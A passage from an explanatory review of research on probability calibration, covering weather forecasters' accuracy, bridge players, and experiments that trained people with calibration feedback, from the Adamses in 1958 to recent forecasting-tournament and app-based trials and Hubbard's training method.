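The errors were lopsided. A quarter of the true values fell in a low range that the forecasts had given only a 7% chance. Another quarter fell in a high range that had been given a 21% chance, which is nearly right. The forecasts were therefore too high as well as too narrow. However, each person made only about 45 forecasts, and if all 28 people were forecasting the same days, a single cold or dry spell could have made them all look overconfident. The longer periods and unfamiliar categories may also have hurt their results. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that people who forecast the weather can give good probabilities for every question about it.

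### Possible explanations

Forecasters have several advantages over someone taking a quiz. They make similar forecasts every day, soon learn what happened, know how often it usually rains and have computers to help them.

Computer guidance had little effect in the one experiment that examined it, reported by Murphy and Winkler (1973) in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle gave a probability of rain after studying everything except the computer's own probability, then gave a second one after seeing it. The second forecasts moved about 20% of the way towards the computer's figure, and the forecasters' scores barely changed. The computer did slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle. The computer's figure might have had more effect if the forecasters had seen it first, but they clearly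 were not just copying it.

Knowing how often it usually rains must help forecasters with calibration, but it can't fully explain how well calibrated they are. In St. Louis, the official gauge had recorded rain in 18.4% of comparable periods over 15 earlier years. During the experiment it rained in 22.7% of periods, and the forecasters' average probability was much closer to that figure, so they were responding to that winter's weather. In Denver, the forecasters' temperature ranges were less than half as wide as ranges based on past records, and were better calibrated.

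The evidence on whether experience improves forecasts is mixed. The national results of 1967–68 were better than those of Williams and Root, as one would expect if practice helped. But in an experiment seven years after the national programme began, forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle gave rain probabilities that were too high. Murphy's point about artificial experiments does not explain this very well, because the forecasters made these forecasts while on duty. The Denver forecasters had mainly practised with rain, yet two of them gave good temperature ranges after some instruction and a few trial forecasts. Murphy and Winkler thought that the Denver group did better than Alpert and Raiffa's students because the forecasters knew the subject.

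Formal training in probability is unlikely to explain the forecasters' skill in using probabilities. After the 1972 survey, Murphy and Winkler recommended that the service teach its forecasters probability and statistics, because they showed some confusion about what their probabilities meant. Many had evidently learned to use the numbers without being able to explain them clearly.

### Feedback on related cases

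Gideon Keren's 1987 study of bridge players suggests that practice combined with feedback may explain good calibration. In bridge, two partnerships bid for a contract, which commits the winning bidders to taking a certain number of tricks. Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed, and they learned the outcome as soon as they had played the hand. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

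Keren argued that feedback helps when the cases are related. A bridge player who fails in several contracts that seemed safe can be more cautious about the next similar hand, but learning that the spleen filters blood doesn't help anyone answer a question about the latitude of New York. This argument fits the weather forecasters, who face the same question every day, and it would explain why people remain overconfident on quizzes despite the feedback they get in ordinary life.

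However, the amateurs also played related hands and quickly saw the results. They may have needed more practice, or they may have lacked the knowledge to learn from their mistakes. Or perhaps people who judge the odds badly rarely become experts, in which case the game selected good judges rather than training them.

Two other cases show that repeated feedback is not always enough. Pratt asked an expert to predict attendance at 175 films or double features in two local cinemas over more than a year. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the expert learned the results throughout, but only 37% of them fell inside the expert's 50% ranges. The only sign of improvement came in the first few days. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned the actual results afterwards. They knew how skilled they were compared with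 others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident. This does not contradict Keren's result, because predicting one's own success over a whole session leaves more room for wishful thinking than judging a single contract.

None of the forecasting records had a comparison group that did the same work without feedback. They show that some people became well calibrated, but not how much of this was due to feedback rather than expertise, the choice of questions or the departure of people who were bad at the job. Even the evidence of improvement after 1965 comes from comparing different offices in different years. A weather service could have settled much of this by choosing half of its offices at random and sending their new forecasters a monthly calibration curve. New forecasters in the other offices would still have seen each day's weather,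 so if those who received the curves had improved faster, the curves would have been the likely reason.

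## Experiments that trained people with feedback

In 1958, the psychologists Pauline and Joe Adams tested whether feedback improved people's calibration. In each of five sessions, participants classified 156 pairs of words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and said how confident they were in each answer. After each session, 14 people saw their calibration curves and the tallies behind them. Six others saw only a count of their responses, not which ones were correct. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 48% in the trained group between the first day and the fifth, with 13 of the 14 improving, and rose by 36% in the control group. Six people are too few to show that practice without feedback makes calibration worse, but the result suggests that practice alone did not produce the trained group's improvement.

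In 1961 the Adamses described a test of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks other than the ones used in training. Over four days, sixteen participants estimated the percentage of blue dots in a display, judged whether general statements were true, and compared weights while blindfolded. Eight of them got calibration feedback. On the fifth day everyone judged pairs of words, a new task for both groups, and the trained group's confidence matched its accuracy significantly better than the other group's did. Apart from one study in 1962, Lichtenstein and colleagues found no further work on the subject for more than ten years, and none of the later authors they reviewed had cited the Adamses.

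### Two ways to close the gap

In a 1962 study, Stuart Oskamp gave 28 psychology undergraduates the personality-test profiles of 200 men in a veterans' hospital and asked whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient. He then split the students into two matched groups, who judged the same profiles again with different training.

One group got four simple rules, such as calling a profile psychiatric if a certain score was 55 or higher, and for part of the session found out which answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, matching the best experienced clinicians, while their average confidence stayed at 78%. The other group saw their calibration curves after every 50 profiles and discussed with the experimenter how to improve them. Their accuracy stayed at 68% and their confidence fell from 78% to 74%.

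Both groups became better calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy at each level fell from .17 to .10 in the group that learned the rules, and from .15 to .11 in the group that worked on calibration. But only the first group would have become more useful to the hospital for sorting its patients. No group judged the profiles a second time without training, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

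### Training people to give better ranges

Alpert and Raiffa had cut surprises from about 34% to 19% with one round of feedback. Two later studies gave people several rounds, and Lichtenstein and colleagues list the results for the first and last sessions:

| Study and method | Sessions | Interquartile index (ideal 50) | Surprises (ideal 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer and Borcherding (1973), fractiles | 4 | 23 to 38 | 39% to 12% |
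| Schaefer and Borcherding (1973), imaginary sample | 4 | 16 to 48 | 50% to 6% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace (1974), group of 18 | 5 | 39 to 49 | 32% to 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace (1974), group of 30 | 6 | 30 to 45 | 46% to 24% |

Schaefer and Borcherding had 22 students estimate 18 proportions per session, all about the students' own group, using two methods for each. In the less familiar method, a person describes an imaginary survey that would tell them as much as they feel they already know. For example, someone who thinks about 60% of the group prefer scotch, and feels about as sure as if they had asked ten people, answers "six out of ten". The experimenter calculates a range from that answer.

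The students found this method very difficult and started badly, but their final ranges were better than the ones they gave as fractiles. One possible reason is that the width of the whole range depends on a single number, the size of the imaginary survey. Dividing that number by four roughly doubles the width, so a student who learns that their ranges are too narrow can change one number instead of moving several fractiles by the right amounts.

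Pickhardt and Wallace's groups ended with nearly ideal middle ranges but at least ten times as many surprises as they should have had. Even with extra sessions, they got no further than Alpert and Raiffa's students did in one, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. In Pickhardt and Wallace's production game, ranges did not improve over 17 simulated days, which suggests that people learn less from watching events unfold than from seeing a summary of their own errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention no untrained comparison group in either study. Schaefer and Borcherding's students may also have learned about their group's tastes during the study, which would have made later questions easier.

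### Eleven sessions of 200 questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran the most thorough early experiments, reported in *Training for calibration*. In each of 11 sessions, people in the first experiment answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions, enough to avoid most of the false feedback that short tests give. After each session they received their calibration curve and several scores, including the Brier score, and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with an experimenter.

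Participants learned a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. A second experiment with only three training sessions produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training, so some people had little to gain, which an average improvement doesn't show.

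A skill that takes practice would normally improve more gradually, but a single round of feedback is enough to learn a rule such as "when I feel 85% sure, I should say 75%". Trainees who follow such a rule are relabelling their own numbers, as a listener could do for a forecaster with a known record. *The Psychology of Confidence* similarly suggests that the methods that had worked may have taught people how to change their numbers without giving them a better feeling for how much they knew.

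Eric Stone and Ryan Opel reviewed the 1980 experiments twenty years later and reported that the feedback had improved calibration but not resolution. This fits the relabelling explanation, because relabelling cannot improve resolution.

Such a rule can still be useful, because someone who stops saying "certain" when they are right only 80% of the time will make fewer serious mistakes. But the right adjustment depends on how hard the questions are. A trainee who learns to take ten points off their confidence on a hard quiz will become underconfident if they do the same on easy questions.

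### Trained people and calibration researchers

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this directly in a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* They gave 500 questions to 15 people they had trained three months to a year earlier, 12 untrained people, and eight people who knew the research on overconfidence: themselves, two of their assistants and four other psychologists.

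The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first. The experimenters divided the larger number in each question by the smaller, and classed the half of the questions with the largest ratios as easy. Because this measure of difficulty didn't depend on people's answers, it avoided the statistical artefact that affects many comparisons of hard and easy questions. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

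| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration term (lower is better) | .0118 | .0055 | .0100 |
| "Certain" answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal 1) | .37 | .30 | .60 |

All eight researchers were underconfident. Nobody had tested them before they took up the subject, but 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, similar people who knew nothing about calibration, had once been severely overconfident. The researchers had apparently learned from reading about other people's mistakes, and then overcorrected. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought that readers who knew about both errors should be able to avoid them, and offered to analyse the results of the first 40 who wrote in to try.

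The bottom row of the table shows sensitivity, or how much people's confidence changed with the difficulty of the questions. Sensitivity is the difference in average confidence between easy and hard questions, divided by the difference in accuracy. Accuracy differed by about 24 points, so trained people's sensitivity of .30 means that their confidence differed by only about seven points. On this measure they were no better than untrained people.

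This makes the trained group's good calibration score harder to interpret. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the group would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where it got 63% right. It got 67% right on this test, the same as in its last training session. The experimenters acknowledged that the group may just have been lucky that the test was about as hard as its training quizzes. The same estimate for the untrained group was about 78%, so that group might have had the better calibration score on an easier test.

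The original figures show that the researchers were clearly more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, at .60 against .37, and the least sensitive researcher did better than most people in the other groups. *The Psychology of Confidence*, published three years later, says that the researchers' calibration curves were "just as flat" as those of untrained people and that they had only lowered their average confidence, but the original figures are the better guide. The figures don't establish whether studying calibration made the researchers more sensitive or whether people who are good at this sort of judgment tend to study it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were both above average even among the eight researchers, wrote that they did not know how they had done it.

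An earlier experiment showed the same limit. Clarke (1960) had five listeners identify words through noise, state their confidence, and mark their own results after each of 12 practice tests. All five ended up well calibrated overall, but this was an average of two opposite errors: they were overconfident on words that were hard to make out and underconfident on clear ones.

### Warnings and reasons

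Easier methods mostly failed. *The Psychology of Confidence* reviewed attempts to correct overconfidence and found that warning people, urging them to be careful, raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions made no difference. In one experiment, people sorted questions into piles by how much they knew about them, then gave one probability for each pile. This made them compare questions and reconsider each one, but they were about as overconfident as people who answered in the usual way. Alpert and Raiffa's plea to spread the extremes may have worked because it came with a report of how badly the students had done.

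Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) got better results by asking people why they might be wrong. *The Psychology of Confidence* reports that people got more answers right, perhaps because they noticed some of their errors, and became less confident, perhaps because they remembered things that had not come to mind at first. Searching for contrary evidence could therefore improve the judgment itself, which feedback on calibration does not seem to do.

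Asking people why they might be wrong may itself hint that they should sound less sure. In 1983, Ruth Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein tried to avoid that hint. They gave some people a statement to judge true or false, and gave others the same question with a second possible answer. The second answer should prompt people to consider alternatives without suggesting that anyone doubts their knowledge. People who saw both answers were less overconfident, which supports the idea that considering alternatives helps. In the same study, however, listing reasons both for and against an answer did not help. Each person answered only ten questions at a time, so a modest benefit would have been easy to miss. Reasons in favour may also cancel the benefit of reasons against.

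### Kadane and Lichtenstein's objection

Kadane and Lichtenstein had a more basic doubt about whether calibration is the right thing to teach. Their argument depends on whether people learn the outcomes as they go along.

Suppose a bag is equally likely to contain 20% or 80% red balls. Someone draws a ball many times, putting it back each time, and a forecaster states the chance of red before each draw. If the forecaster never sees the balls, the right answer is always 50%. But the forecaster expects to be badly calibrated, because about 20% or about 80% of the draws will turn out red. A forecaster who sees each ball before the next forecast will soon give probabilities close to 20% or 80%, and can expect to be well calibrated in the long run.

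The first forecaster's curve doesn't show a mistake for a trainer to correct. This objection matters more for forecasts that share a cause than for general-knowledge quizzes, where being wrong about the spleen has little to do with being wrong about the Suez Canal. It doesn't explain why untrained people in so many different experiments erred in the same direction.

### Later trials

By 2000 it was fairly clear that feedback could reduce overconfidence, but less clear whether it improved anything else. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two kinds of training on the same task. "Discrimination" is their word for resolution. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked them for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups, and then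 judged 100 more.

One group saw their own calibration curves and got a few minutes of personal advice, another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task.

| | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 to 10.6 points | 17.6 to 18.4 | 18.8 to 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 to −2.2 points | 4.1 to 11.2 | 4.9 to 2.3 |
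| Resolution, hard slides (higher is better) | .048 to .039 | .054 to .092 | .055 to .056 |

Calibration feedback reduced students' overconfidence but did not help them tell the periods apart. The lecture did, raising their accuracy on the hard slides from 57% to 71%. But their confidence rose even faster than their accuracy, so gaining a little expertise made them more overconfident, at least on the easy slides.

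The feedback group's results also look like the effect of a general rule. Their overconfidence fell by eight points on the hard slides, where they needed it to fall, and by six on the easy slides, where their confidence had been nearly right and became slightly too low. The evidence for the gain was not very strong, because on the hard slides overconfidence fell significantly more than in the untrained group, but the calibration term did not fall significantly more.

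An earlier experiment by Benson and Önkal (1992), which Stone and Opel describe, had people forecast football games. Feedback on calibration reduced their overconfidence. Feedback on resolution, which is how well they separated likely wins from unlikely ones, improved nothing, evidently because telling people they do this badly doesn't show them how to do it better.

More recent trials have tested whether short courses improve real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than 30 minutes. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Because the training was not about football, this is evidence of transfer to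 another subject, while the 1980 experiments had found only partial transfer. The comparison relied on statistically matching similar students, which can miss unmeasured differences between them.

*Developing expert political judgment* reports larger tests, run in forecasting tournaments on world politics that the US intelligence community backed. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. The training taught several things at once, and its designers could not say which had helped. Brier scores combine calibration with resolution, so the improvement may not have come from better calibration alone.

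*Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide for organisations, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. The experiments support the role of feedback more than that of repetition, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees gained almost nothing from ten further sessions.

### Hubbard's procedure

Hubbard's exercises combine the two kinds of question that the laboratory studies used. *Does calibrated probability assessment training work?*, a forum post about *How to Measure Anything*, describes the sample test in the book's fifth chapter. Readers give 90% ranges for quantities such as the air distance from Los Angeles to New York. They also judge statements such as "Napoleon was born on Corsica" true or false and say how confident they are.

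The range questions resemble Alpert and Raiffa's. A 90% range is easier to check than a 98% one because, on 20 questions, a calibrated person should miss about two with 90% ranges but would usually miss none with 98% ranges. The true-or-false questions resemble those in *Training for calibration*. Someone who attended a webinar by Hubbard's company described it in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* as essentially a shortened version of that 1980 exercise. These resemblances do not show where Hubbard got the idea.

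The same participant describes what a trainee might discover after a few hours and hundreds of questions: "When I'm 80% confident, I'm right only 65% of the time". The suggested remedy is to say 65% whenever you feel the way you did when you used to say 80%. Relabelling like this could explain why the people trained in 1980 learned so much from their first feedback and so little afterwards.

Hubbard presents data from his own trainees as evidence that the practice also improves forecasts of future events. His examples include chief technology officers who made more accurate predictions. A trainer's records of his own clients are weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but they cover the people and decisions he designed the training for, whereas most of the experiments tested students on quizzes.
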